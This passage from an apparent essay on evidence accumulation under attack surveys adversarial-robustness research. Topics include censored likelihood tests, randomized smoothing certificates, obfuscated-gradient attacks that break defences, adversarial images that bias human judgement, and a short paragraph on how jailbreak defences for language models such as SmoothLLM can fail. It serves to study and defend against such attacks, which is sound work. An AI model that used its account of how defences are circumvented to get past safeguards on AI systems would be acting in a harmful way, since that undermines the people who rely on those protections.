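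This result comes from only ten people. The researchers excluded two others who had not finished the experiment and four whose estimates barely followed the motion. But Talluri and colleagues found the same pattern in a numerical task, so the bias is not limited to vision. In that older data, 21 people saw eight two-digit numbers, judged whether their mean was above 50, and then saw eight more and estimated the mean of all sixteen.

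With this kind of overweighting, random errors no longer cancel out. Those that support the currently favoured option count for more than those against it, so on average they push the decision towards that option. As an example, a decision maker favours the wrong answer, and each new item of evidence is normally distributed, with a mean of 0.3 towards the correct answer and a standard deviation of 1. If all evidence is weighted equally, each item moves the total 0.30 towards the correct answer on average. If confirming items have a weight of 1.2 and contrary items 0.8, the average movement falls to 0.13. At weights of 1.5 and 0.5, the total moves an average of 0.12 towards the wrong answer with each item, even though the evidence itself favours the correct one on average. The direction reverses when confirming items count about 2.1 times as much as contrary ones.

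Confidence makes the bias worse. In *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias*, people who were highly confident in a decision processed later evidence selectively, in favour of their choice. A strong early push toward one option tends to produce quick, confident wrong answers, which may be the hardest to correct with later evidence.

The contrary evidence may still be available in the brain. *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex* reports measurements of human brain activity taken to find the stage at which the bias enters. The researchers found no sign that a choice made the sensory cortex encode later evidence less precisely. The bias appeared in how later stages used that evidence, and the posterior parietal cortex played an important part. If that is right, a person could in principle correct the error by reweighting evidence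 the brain has already taken in.

People also collect evidence unequally. In *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs*, participants who were free to choose what to look at looked more at the option they had already picked, especially when confident. They then tended to keep their original choice even when it was wrong. This effect disappeared when the experimenter controlled what they saw. Biased collection cannot be the whole explanation, because Talluri and colleagues controlled the displays and still found overweighting. More time for research may therefore do little for someone who uses it to look for support for an option they already favour.

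### Discounting unusual items

Unequal weights can also protect a decision from noise. When people average a set of items, such as the colours of several shapes, they tend to give less weight to the unusual ones, which psychologists call robust averaging. *Robust averaging protects decisions from noise in neural computations* reviews the earlier findings. Haberman and Whitney showed that people discount a face with an unusual expression when they judge the average emotion of a group. De Gardelle and Summerfield (2011) found the same for outlying colours and shapes.

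Robust averaging, which gives extreme items less weight, wastes information when all items are equally reliable, because an ideal observer would weight them equally. *Robust averaging protects decisions from noise in neural computations* presents it as a protection against noise in the brain's own calculations rather than against deliberately misleading evidence. But it would also weaken an attack that relied on a few extreme items.

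Which items count as unusual depends on what the observer has seen on recent trials, so an attacker who could supply most of that recent experience might make the honest items look unusual. Robust averaging discounts items that don't fit the other evidence, whereas confirmation bias discounts evidence that doesn't fit an answer the person has already given.

### Limiting how much one item can count

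Statisticians reached a similar idea by studying how Wald's sequential test fails. The test multiplies the likelihood ratios of successive observations, and Ramdas, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that a single ratio close to zero or infinity can overturn the result. With normal evidence and v = s = 1, an uncorrupted observation over one unit of time adds an average of 2 to the log likelihood ratio. A corrupted observation of −50 subtracts 100, as much as fifty uncorrupted observations add on average.

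Huber (1965), in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test*, proposed a remedy, the censored probability ratio test. It sets a lower limit c′ and an upper limit c″, and replaces any likelihood ratio outside them with the nearer limit:

censored ratio = max(c′, min(c″, ratio))

The test then combines the censored ratios the way Wald's test combines the originals. Huber assumed that the true distribution of the data lies near the one the statistician has in mind, and proved that with suitable limits the test has the best worst-case performance. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (Saha and Ramdas, 2024) extends the method to hypotheses that are not fully specified. Its tests limit the rate of false alarms even when an attacker can alter a fraction ε of the data in any way and the analyst decides when to stop by looking at the results.

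A simple example shows how much protection a limit gives. Suppose that each item can count for no less than −1 and no more than +1, that honest items average 0.3 towards the correct answer, and that the attacker controls a fraction ε of the items. The attacker's best strategy is to make every one of them count −1. The average contribution per item is then

0.3(1 − ε) − ε

which is above zero if ε is less than 0.3/1.3, or about 0.23. Below that fraction, the total ends up on the correct side if there are enough items. Without the limit, one item can decide the outcome. In a set of 1,000, the 999 honest items add up to about 300, and a single item of −400 outweighs them all.

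The limit turns an attack of unlimited strength into a push of known size, with v = 0.3(1 − ε) and u = ε, so the earlier results for a constant push apply. If each honest item is either +1 or −1, about 40 items give 98 per cent accuracy when there is no attack. When the attacker controls a fifth of the items, the same accuracy requires about 1,800. If the attacker's share is above 0.23, extra items make the error more certain.

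The fraction of dishonest items that a decision maker can tolerate depends on how strongly the honest items agree. If the honest items average m, that fraction is m/(1 + m), which reaches one half only when every honest item counts +1. An attacker who can add items freely, for example by posting fake product reviews, can exceed any such threshold, so something outside the calculation must keep the dishonest fraction ε low.

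When nobody is attacking, a decision maker that limits the weight of each item can need only slightly more evidence. For normally distributed evidence with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, capping each item at −1 and +1 lowers the average to 0.33. It also reduces the random variation, so the decision maker needs only about 3 per cent more items to reach the same accuracy.

### The error that remains

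Limiting each item's influence on an estimate does not remove an attacker's influence. Suppose someone wants to find the centre of a large set of normally distributed measurements, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, after an attacker has replaced 10 per cent of them. The attacker can move the mean as far as they like by making the false values large enough. The median, the value with half of the data on each side, is much harder to move.

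If the attacker places all the false values far above the rest, the half of the data below the median x is all honest, so 0.9Φ(x) = 0.5 and x = 0.14. Making the false values even larger has no further effect, because the median depends only on which side of it they fall. Collecting more data does not reduce this bias either, if a tenth of the new data is also false. Beyond about a hundred measurements, random error is smaller than the bias, so extra data brings little improvement.

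No other method can guarantee a smaller error against this attacker. Suppose two sets of honest data, centred at −0.14 and +0.14, have bell curves that overlap almost completely. The attacker can make the two combined distributions identical by adding 10 per cent of false values to each set in the places where the other set has more data. An analyst could not then tell which centre was the true one, and any single estimate would be at least 0.14 away from one of them.

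As with the clerk's faulty scale, the bias may not change a choice. If the true centre is 0.5, a shift of 0.14 still leaves the median above zero.

This protection assumes that the attacker controls only some of the items. A faint pattern across a whole photograph changes every pixel a little, and the current in the monkeys' area MT altered the evidence throughout the motion. No item stands out in these cases, so a limit cannot single out the altered evidence. If honest items have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker lowers every one by 0.75, the average is −0.25 without a limit and −0.17 with each item cut off at −1 and +1, so the total moves towards the wrong answer either way.

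## Ways to remove a consistent shift

When a shift affects all of the evidence, limiting the weight of single items cannot remove it. The decision maker needs information from outside the running total, which may be knowledge of the distortion, feedback on earlier decisions, or evidence that an attacker cannot alter. Without any of these, adding random noise to the input can still give some protection if the attacker can make only small changes.

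### Knowing the distortion

After someone stares at a rotating spiral, a still spiral seems to rotate the other way, an illusion called the motion after-effect. In *Introspective inference counteracts perceptual distortion*, Mihali, Broeker and colleagues (2023) tested whether people who know about the illusion can correct for it. In each of two experiments, 22 people watched a spiral rotate for three seconds and then judged the direction of a second, much slower spiral. In some blocks they reported which way they saw it move, and in others which way they believed it was really moving. They had practised with the illusion beforehand and learned that it could make a still spiral seem to rotate, but they received no feedback during the main task.

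The researchers measured the illusion by finding the speed at which a person gave each answer half of the time. Watching the first spiral shifted this speed, and asking people what they believed shifted it back. In the first experiment, the correction was about right on average but varied widely between people. In the second, which used an eye tracker to make sure that nobody avoided the illusion by looking away, people tended to correct too much. This may be because their training demonstrated the illusion with a spiral that rotated for 30 seconds, which led them to expect a stronger illusion than three seconds of motion produced.

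People said that they still saw the false motion while they were correcting for it, so the correction seems to have come after the first encoding of the image. They might have reinterpreted the evidence using what they knew, or they might simply have favoured one button. Favouring a button would have shifted their choices but not their confidence or response times. All three shifted together, and a formal comparison of Bayesian models favoured the account in which people reinterpreted the evidence. As a check, the researchers told seven other people to press "left" whenever they were unsure. This shifted choices without a matching shift in confidence or response times.

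Mihali and colleagues also fitted a drift-diffusion model, in which the correction appeared as a shift in the starting point. They take this as further evidence that the change occurs before the response stage. This evidence is weak on its own, because rewards and expectations can also shift the starting point without changing what people see. The confidence results distinguish better between the two explanations.

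The illusion also faded in slower answers, as the effect of a head start does. A head start in the other direction can cancel it at any viewing time. A single correction cancels a push exactly at only one moment. If a push lowers the total by 0.5 per unit of time, adding 0.5 at the beginning cancels it after one unit. After four units the push has taken away 2, so 1.5 remains uncorrected. To cancel a push throughout, the decision maker has to correct the evidence at every moment.

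The correction does not have to be exact, as long as the remaining shift is smaller than the signal. Suppose that displays move left or right with a signal of 1, and a consistent shift adds 1.5 towards "left". Without a correction, long viewing leads to the wrong answer on every rightward display. Subtracting 1.0 leaves a shift of 0.5, and long viewing then gives the right answer in both directions. Subtracting 3.0 leaves a shift of 1.5 towards "right", which makes the answers wrong on leftward displays instead. Any correction between 0.5 and 2.5 works. The range is narrower for weaker signals, so the overcorrection in the second experiment would have caused errors mainly on the slowest spirals.

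This remedy requires knowing the direction of the distortion and roughly its size. Knowing only that a distortion exists may not be enough. The Müller-Lyer illusion still biased people who knew they should ignore the arrowheads. An attacker can also choose a new direction each time. If attacks push left and right equally often, the average push is zero, and no fixed correction helps.

### Feedback over many decisions

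A decision maker who does not know the bias in advance may be able to learn it from past errors. Suppose the clerk's scale reads 150 grams light, enough to make a 1,100-gram parcel seem under the 1,000-gram limit. The clerk weighs 16 parcels whose true weights are known and averages the errors. Each error is −150 grams plus a random part with a standard deviation of 100 grams, so the average estimates the bias to within about 25 grams (one standard error). The clerk can then add about 150 grams to every later reading. Averaging repeated readings of one parcel could not remove the bias, but averaging errors is an efficient way to measure it when the true weights are known.

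Brains can recover from interference over many trials, but the best example here may not involve feedback. When Fetsch and colleagues used light to silence small clusters of motion-sensitive neurons in area MT, the effect on monkeys' choices faded over 10 to 40 minutes. In the ten longest sessions, the light shifted choices by the equivalent of 3.5 per cent coherence during the first 500 trials and by 0.7 per cent afterwards. The light continued to suppress the neurons, reducing their firing on the trials in this analysis by 28 per cent early in the sessions and by 40 per cent later.

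Fetsch and colleagues doubt that the monkeys, which received juice for correct answers, learned to discount neurons whose signals led to fewer rewards. The monkeys earned about 4 per cent more rewards on trials with the light than on trials without it, because the bias was small and their sensitivity to motion had slightly improved. The rewards therefore gave them little reason to discount the silenced neurons.

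Feedback also cannot easily explain why the light had almost no effect on longer trials. Long and short trials came in random order, and the light silenced the neurons just as much at the start of both, so the monkeys could not have known in advance which trials needed a correction. If, as the researchers speculate, the brain switched to other neurons partway through a trial, it may have learned with practice to rely on them from the start. The monkeys would then have recovered because they had other sources of evidence.

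By contrast, the biases from electrical stimulation stayed stable for whole sessions in one of the same monkeys. This might be because electrical stimulation excites neurons rather than silencing them, or because it uses electricity rather than light.

Learning from feedback also requires that the distortion stay the same from one decision to the next and that someone find out the right answers. A single attack meets neither condition, because the defender discovers the error only after the attack has succeeded, and the correction helps only if someone tries the same attack again. A patient attacker could behave honestly while the defender collects feedback and attack afterwards.

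### A source the attacker does not control

A second source of evidence can reveal a bias on the very first decision. Suppose the clerk now has two scales. One reads 150 grams light and the other has no bias, and both have random errors of 100 grams. Write m for the true weight of the parcel. After n readings on each scale, the averages are

faulty scale: m − 150 + random error

sound scale: m + random error

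Subtracting the second from the first gives −150 plus a random error with a standard deviation of 100√(2/n) grams. The true weight cancels, so the difference measures the bias even if nobody knows what the parcel weighs. Readings from the faulty scale alone cannot reveal the bias, because a 1,100-gram parcel on that scale gives the same distribution of readings as a 950-gram parcel on a sound one.

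In the table, a clerk weighs the 1,100-gram parcel on both scales. The alarm goes off when the scales' average readings differ by more than a threshold, set so that two sound scales would stay within it for 95 per cent of parcels.

| Readings on each scale | Accuracy, faulty scale alone | Accuracy, average of both scales | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
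| 16 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

The main advantage of a second source is that more time makes the bias easier to detect, whereas with one scale it made the clerk's error more certain. Extra readings reduce the random error in the difference between the two sources, leaving the bias.

A difference of −150 grams could mean that the first scale reads 150 grams light or that the second reads 150 grams heavy, so the clerk still has to decide what to do about the alarm. Averaging the two readings halves the bias, even if the clerk doesn't know which scale is wrong. That is enough here, because the remaining bias is 75 grams and the parcel is 100 grams over the limit. If the first scale read more than 200 grams light, the average would also give the wrong answer in the long run. A third scale would help if the clerk could be sure that at most one of the three was faulty, because the two accurate ones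 would agree.

All of this works only if the two sources have different biases. If the same workshop calibrated both scales with the same inaccurate weight, they will agree closely but both be wrong. An attacker who can reach both scales can shift them by the same amount, which keeps the difference between their readings at zero and gives the clerk less reason to worry than before. The defender therefore needs evidence other than the readings that the attacker cannot control the second source or copy the attack to it.

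The speculation about the silenced MT neurons fits this pattern. The light reached only a small cluster, so the monkeys still had a second source of information in the many other motion-sensitive neurons that were responding normally to the same dots.

### Adding noise to the input

A defender who has only a photograph can still change how the software processes it. In randomized smoothing, the defender makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, runs an ordinary classifier on them and returns the most common answer. Earlier researchers had proposed the method and proved weaker guarantees for it. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) worked out exactly how large an alteration to the image can be without changing the most common answer.

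Let the added noise be normal with standard deviation σ in every pixel value, on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1. Let pA be the probability that the classifier gives the leading answer to a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Then no alteration of overall size less than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can change the majority answer. Overall size again means the square root of the summed squared changes, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the formula gives R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. Researchers call R the certified radius, because the guarantee covers every alteration within that distance of the image.

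With two possible answers, the proof works by finding the classifier that an attack of a given size would hurt most. Among all classifiers that give the leading answer with probability pA, it is the one with a flat boundary at right angles to the attack. The boundary must then lie σΦ⁻¹(pA) away from the image, since that is the distance at which a share pA of the noisy copies falls on the near side. An attack of size δ moves the whole cloud of copies towards the boundary by δ, and the probability of the original answer becomes

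Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − δ/σ)

This has the same form as the formula for accuracy under a constant push. Φ⁻¹(pA) corresponds to the signal and δ/σ to the push, and the original answer keeps its majority as long as the push is smaller than the signal. In the example, an attack of size 0.3 lowers the probability from 90 to 75 per cent, which a vote among many copies easily corrects. An attack of size 1.0 lowers it to 24 per cent, so adding more copies to the vote makes the wrong answer more certain.

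Running more copies does not enlarge the true radius, because pA depends on the image, the classifier and σ, not on the number of copies. More copies only let the defender estimate pA more precisely and so certify more of that radius. Suppose that 90 per cent of the copies receive the leading answer and the defender wants 99.9 per cent confidence in the guarantee. The defender can certify a radius of about 0.38 after 100 copies, 0.56 after 1,000, 0.61 after 10,000 and 0.63 after 100,000, approaching the true radius of 0.64.

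The defender can get a larger radius by adding more noise. If pA stayed at 0.9, doubling σ would double R. But more noise hides more of the picture, which lowers pA and causes more mistakes on unattacked images. Cohen and colleagues measured this tradeoff on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The smoothed classifier that did best at a radius of 0.5 gave correct and certified answers for 49 per cent of images, and classified 67 per cent correctly without an attack. For the classifier that did best at a radius of 3.0, the figures were 12 and 44 per cent.

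Adding noise does not protect a classifier that is a weighted sum with a cut-off, like the simple cat detector described earlier. The noise raises the score as often as it lowers it, so the majority answer is the same as the answer without noise, as Cohen and colleagues prove. Smoothing does help a more complicated classifier whose answer flips in small pockets close to the image. An attacker can find such a pocket, but most of the noisy copies fall outside it.

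Smoothing therefore works without knowledge of the particular attack, provided the classifier can recognise noisy images and the attacker stays within the radius.

### What a certificate covers

The second requirement is strict. An attack of size 0.64, spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 values of a colour photograph, changes each value by less than half a step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. A change of 8 steps to every value, a common limit in tests of attacks, has an overall size of about 12. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that certified radii are typically smaller than changes too faint to see, and concludes that no defence yet combines guarantees, practical protection and the ability to work on large systems.

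Certification is also slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph to run 100,000 copies. *RRISE* (2026) gives a figure of more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor for certifying 50,000 such photographs, and proposes training a second network to predict the result. Classifying a photograph without certifying the result is much faster, because a clear majority shows up after a few copies. With 100 copies, the classifier took 0.15 seconds, and the vote was too close to give an answer 12 per cent of the time. With 10,000 copies, that fell to 1 per cent.

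Some recent work tries to avoid training a classifier on noisy images by using a second network to clean each noisy copy before an ordinary classifier labels it. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that this cleaning introduces errors that can make the image unlike those the classifier was trained on. They trained the classifier on the most damaging of these errors and report the best certified accuracy so far on three standard image collections, including ImageNet.

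In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) avoid most of the sampling by treating the network as approximately linear near the image and calculating how noise would spread through it. They report almost ten times less computation on standard hardware and speedups of up to 494 times on small devices. They also offer a theoretical argument that the guarantee still holds. But the samples behind their confidence bound come from the approximate distribution, so more samples cannot correct an error in the approximation.

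Even an exact certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same for nearby inputs, not that it is right. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that an image can receive a certificate after an attacker has altered it. If the alteration was larger than the radius, the certificate may protect the wrong answer. In their example, a classifier gives the same answer to every image with probability 0.75, so every image gets a certificate even though the classifier is useless. A large radius, like a large total in the drift-diffusion model, indicates confidence, but how far that confidence can be trusted depends on where the evidence came from.

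There is no obvious way to add a small amount of normally distributed noise to a word, so *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) removes parts of the text at random instead. SmoothLLM, an earlier defence for language models, changes random characters in copies of a prompt and combines the responses. Its guarantee assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) tested this assumption on two kinds of attack and found that success rates fell gradually instead of dropping to zero. It therefore proposes the weaker assumption that an attack may still succeed with some small probability.

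### Attacks on the averaged system

Attackers usually calculate how the classifier's output would change if each pixel changed slightly, then adjust the pixels accordingly. Adding random noise makes this calculation unreliable for any single run, so an attack designed against one run often fails on the next. A defence can look strong in tests for this reason alone, even though an attacker who knows about the noise can plan for it.

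Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how an attacker can get around the defender's randomness. The attacker repeats the calculation over many random runs and averages the results, which gives the direction that does most damage on average. The attacker needs to know how the defender draws the random numbers, but not which ones the defender will draw. Averaging helps the attacker in the same way as it helps the defender, by removing the random variation between runs. This leaves a stable target, because the average over all the noise is a fixed function of the image.

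Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Seven worked by making the attacker's calculation fail, though not all seven used randomness. The researchers defeated six of these completely and one partly, while staying within the limits on the attacker specified for each defence. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* reports that a later evaluation of thirteen defences from 2018 to 2020 found that attackers who adapted to them could break every one.

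This objection defeats a defence that relies on confusing the attacker, but not the guarantee of randomized smoothing. The proof covers every alteration smaller than R, including any chosen by an attacker with full knowledge of the system. Optimising against the average can help an attacker find a successful alteration outside that radius, where the defender has no guarantee. Cohen and colleagues note that an alteration slightly smaller than R, though it would not change the majority, could bring the vote so close to even that the system often declines to answer. More copies would settle some of those close votes.

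A randomised defence without such a proof needs a test in which the attacker optimises against the combined answer. Athalye and colleagues listed warning signs that a defence is only confusing the attacker, such as a crude one-step attack succeeding more often than a careful one. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that a defence can show none of these signs and still fail against an attack designed for it. The paper therefore criticises other researchers for treating the absence of these signs as proof that a defence is sound.

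## Adversarial images and human viewing time

Image classifiers need special defences against photographs altered to fool them, but people seem to have some protection already. The faint patterns that make a classifier label a cat as a dog rarely fool anyone who looks at the picture for a few seconds. Experimenters can test whether viewing time provides this protection by varying how long the picture stays on screen.

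A perturbation made to fool classifiers could have no effect on people. It could degrade the picture, which would make their answers less reliable without favouring any of them. Or it could push people towards the attacker's answer, though less strongly than it pushes a classifier.

The table compares the three possibilities for a short look (T = 0.25) and one 64 times as long (T = 16), with v = s = 1. If the short look lasts 63 milliseconds, the long one lasts about four seconds. Degradation here has the same effect as doubling the noise or halving the signal, and the push is u = 0.5. In the last two columns, neither available answer is right, as when a person sees an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and has to answer "dog" or "cat". The picture then favours neither answer, so only the push moves the total, and the share of people who choose the attacker's answer is Φ(u√T/s).

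| Effect of the perturbation | Accuracy, short look | Accuracy, long look | Attacker's answer when neither is right, short look | Attacker's answer when neither is right, long look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | above 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Degradation | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Push of 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.98 |

When people make mistakes after a glimpse and recover after a longer look, an experimenter cannot tell whether degradation of the image or a weak push toward a wrong answer caused the mistakes, because both give the same accuracy. The experimenter can distinguish them by using pictures with no right answer, on which a push should become more effective with more viewing time.

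### Fooling people at a glance

Attackers cannot calculate each pixel's effect on a brain as they can for a classifier. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* therefore relied on transfer, the tendency of a perturbation that fools several classifiers to fool others that the attacker has never examined. The researchers optimised each perturbation against ten classifiers at once and kept only those that fooled all ten. They gave the classifiers an extra first layer that blurs the picture increasingly towards its edges, as the eye does when it looks at the centre. No pixel value changed by more than 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, a change that is noticeable on a screen but leaves the object easy to recognise.

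Thirty-eight people judged whether pictures showed a dog or a cat, a spider or a snake, or broccoli or cabbage. Each picture appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions). Ten high-contrast random patterns, each shown for 20 milliseconds, followed to interrupt the brain's processing of the picture. The participants then had more than two seconds to press a button.

As a control, the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the same picture. The flipped version contains the same changes in brightness, but they no longer line up with the ears or whiskers they were designed to alter. On two classifiers outside the original ten, the upright perturbations succeeded 57 to 89 per cent of the time, and the flipped ones changed the answer at most 1.5 per cent of the time. If the perturbations only degraded the picture for people, the flipped ones should have done about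 as much harm as the upright ones.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report that in the same data, people's error rate was between 4 and 9 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval) with upright perturbations than with flipped ones. However, accuracy was lower with the upright perturbation in only 61 of 91 cases, where each case is one person judging one pair of categories.

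The flipped control leaves one objection open. An upright perturbation might cover features that people need, such as the outline of an ear, while a flipped one covers something unimportant. The upright perturbation would then cause more errors by hiding those features, without pushing people towards the other answer. The researchers therefore also showed pictures for which neither answer was right, with a slightly larger perturbation. Obscuring parts of an aeroplane gives people no reason to prefer "dog" to "cat", yet they chose the attacker's answer more than half of the time in all three pairs of categories. Together, the two controls are good evidence that the perturbations push people towards the attacker's answer.

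Response times mostly fit this account. When a right answer was available, people were slower on average with the upright perturbation than with the flipped one or none, as they should be if the perturbation pushes against the signal, though only two of the comparisons were statistically reliable. When there was no right answer, people responded faster to groups of images with a stronger bias, as mentioned earlier. This also fits, because the push then provides all of the drift, but a correlation across three pairs of categories is weak evidence.

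When neither answer was right, the bias was clear in the fastest third of answers and undetectable in the slowest third. This is harder to reconcile with a constant push, which should bias fast and slow answers equally. The perturbations may have varied in strength, with strong ones producing quick answers and weak ones producing slow answers. Alternatively, the push may have faded while people were still deciding.

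### How much a longer look helped

Elsayed and colleagues say that their typical images did not fool people who had unlimited time, but they did not test this systematically. Their example is a picture of a spider that people often mistook for a snake after a glimpse. The data on how people saw it with more time come from an email survey of 13 participants after the experiment.

The paper also includes an exception, an altered photograph of a cat that looks like a dog even to someone who studies it. The researchers chose this photograph because the cat already resembled a dog, and they did not use it in the experiment. The drift-diffusion model would lead one to expect this exception, since an alteration too weak to overcome the signal from an ordinary cat can exceed the weaker signal from a doglike one.

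Longer viewing also protects people partly by definition. The researchers chose perturbations small enough that a person with no time limit would still see the original category, and they counted the original photograph's label as correct. If an altered photograph of a cat looked like a dog to everyone, however long they looked, a critic could say it had become a picture of a dog. Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who wants to fool people without a time limit will need a better standard of truth than human labels.

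Veerabadran and colleagues later repeated the cat and dog task without a time limit, with 50 people recruited online. The error rate was 13.5 per cent with upright perturbations and 8.9 per cent with the control. The gap of 4.6 points is within the range found with brief viewing, so unlimited time does not seem to have removed the effect. The comparison is rough because the people and screens were different. The researchers suggest that the perturbation may have hidden useful parts of some pictures. If so, looking for longer could not recover those parts.

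### A small preference without a time limit

In their main experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues used fainter perturbations, which changed any pixel value by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps. People saw two nearly identical versions of one picture side by side and chose, for example, which looked more like a cat. Both versions stayed on the screen, with no time limit, until the person answered.

Almost 400 people took part in each of three experiments, which differed in what the second picture was:

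| Altered picture | Alternative | Average choice of the altered picture |
|---|---|---|
| A cat made more catlike to classifiers | The same cat made less catlike | 53–55 per cent |
| Another object altered towards "cat" | The same object with that perturbation flipped left to right | 55–57 per cent |
| Another object altered towards "cat" | The same object altered towards "truck" | 55–57 per cent |

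The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals. The researchers tested several categories besides cats. Each experiment has a weakness that another addresses. In the first, the perturbation might have sharpened one picture and blurred the other. In the second, the flipped perturbation might have been less noticeable, so people might have chosen the more distorted picture. In the third, when asked about the same pair, people tended to choose one picture as more catlike and the other as more trucklike. A general liking for the sharper or more distorted picture cannot explain this result.

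The bias grew with the size of the perturbation, but it was reliable even at 2 steps. At that size, people in the third experiment chose the attacker's picture on 52 per cent of trials, and a neural network not used to make the perturbations chose it on 85.3 per cent. In a talk, *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023), one of the researchers, puts the human bias at this size at 2 to 3 per cent. People chose the attacker's picture on an average of 55 to 57 per cent of trials over all four sizes, so the average for the three larger sizes must have been roughly 56 to 59 per cent. *Author Correction* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2024) did not affect these results, as it changed only the picture credits for one illustration and added three references.

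Elsayed and Mozer (2024), in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, report that people typically felt their choice was arbitrary and still saw the original object clearly. A preference of 52 per cent therefore does not mean that 2 per cent of people mistook an omelette for a cat. When asked to name single altered pictures, people made few errors even at 16 steps.

In the forced-choice task, both pictures in a pair show the same omelette, so the evidence for "omelette" cancels and a tiny difference in catlikeness can decide the choice. A difference of 0.05 standard deviations of the noise produces a 52 per cent preference. In a naming task, the same difference is weighed against all of the evidence for "omelette". If that evidence is worth 3 standard deviations, the perturbation raises the error rate from 0.13 to 0.16 per cent. Forced choice between matched pictures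 is therefore a very sensitive way to detect the effect of a perturbation, but it greatly exaggerates how often the perturbation would cause a naming mistake.

The small size of the bias also raises a problem for the drift-diffusion model. With the original object cancelled out, nothing opposes the push, so people who kept gathering evidence should have ended up choosing the attacker's picture almost every time. They may have stopped early, since people who feel they are guessing have little reason to keep looking. The push may also have varied between pictures and between people, sometimes favouring the other picture. The formula for the ceiling on accuracy implies that, for a long-run preference of 52 per cent, the average push was only a twentieth of the standard deviation of this variation. Either explanation fits the data, but neither supports the idea that a uniform push keeps growing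 for as long as people look.

### Guessing what the machine saw

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, instead asked whether people could guess the wrong label a classifier had given. They ran eight online experiments, most with 200 people, using five published sets of adversarial images. The images stayed on screen until people answered. Many were meaningless patterns, such as a golden blob that a classifier had labelled a bagel.

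People choosing between the machine's label and a random one picked the machine's 74 per cent of the time. They also did better than chance when the alternative was the machine's second choice, such as "pretzel" for the golden blob. When all 48 labels were available, the machine's label was among people's five most popular answers for 63 per cent of the images, compared with about 10 per cent by chance. In another experiment, people saw handwritten digits with some pixels altered and guessed which other digit the machine had reported. Their guesses matched the machine's answer more often than chance on 73 per cent of the images.

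Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that the agreement was weak and varied greatly between people and images. They argued that people were making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by the short list of possible answers. They ran five experiments, varying the images, the available labels, the method of attack and the data used to train the classifier. When they controlled for these factors, agreement fell almost to chance.

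Part of the dispute is about how to measure agreement. Zhou and Firestone often report the share of people who agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict, which was 98 per cent in the first experiment. That figure can be high even when agreement is modest. If everyone had a 60 per cent chance of agreeing on each of 48 images, about nine in ten people would agree on more than half of them.

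Zhou and Firestone compare the patterns to a cloud that looks like a dog without looking as if it is a dog, and they do not claim that people mistook the patterns for objects. A classifier cannot express that difference because it must give one of its labels. Zhou and Firestone also doubt that people could guess the label when an attack makes tiny changes to every pixel. Their results show that people can notice a resemblance when they have time and a reason to look for it, which is different from seeing it involuntarily.

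### Two explanations for the benefit of time

The simplest explanation for why people correct their mistakes when they see an altered picture for longer than a glimpse is that the bias from the alteration is constant but weaker than the signal from the original picture, so more viewing time favors the right answer. This explanation doesn't require any change in how the brain processes the picture. It fits the small biases found in the paired choices and the observation that most altered pictures do not fool anyone for long.

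The other explanation is that the evidence itself changes. Visual signals first pass quickly from lower to higher areas of the brain, much as they pass through the layers of an ordinary image classifier. Connections within areas and back from higher to lower ones then allow further, recurrent processing. Ortiz (2025) notes that recognising hidden or degraded objects engages this slower processing, while easy objects often need only the first pass. If an attack works mainly on the first pass, later processing could remove its effect. Elsayed and colleagues chose brief exposures partly to limit recurrent processing, and suggest this processing may protect people who have more time.

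Suppose the push starts at u₀ and fades exponentially with time constant τ. By time T it has subtracted u₀τ(1 − exp(−T/τ)) from the total, and this amount never exceeds u₀τ. Like a head start, a fading push has a limited effect, so the signal eventually overcomes it even if the push was stronger at first. The table compares a fading push (u₀ = 2, τ = 0.5) with a constant push of 1.57, which has subtracted the same amount by T = 0.25. As before, v = s = 1 when one answer is right.

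| Time T | Accuracy, constant push | Accuracy, fading push | Attacker's answer when neither is right, constant push | Attacker's answer when neither is right, fading push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.93 | above 0.99 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 0.01 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | 0.60 |

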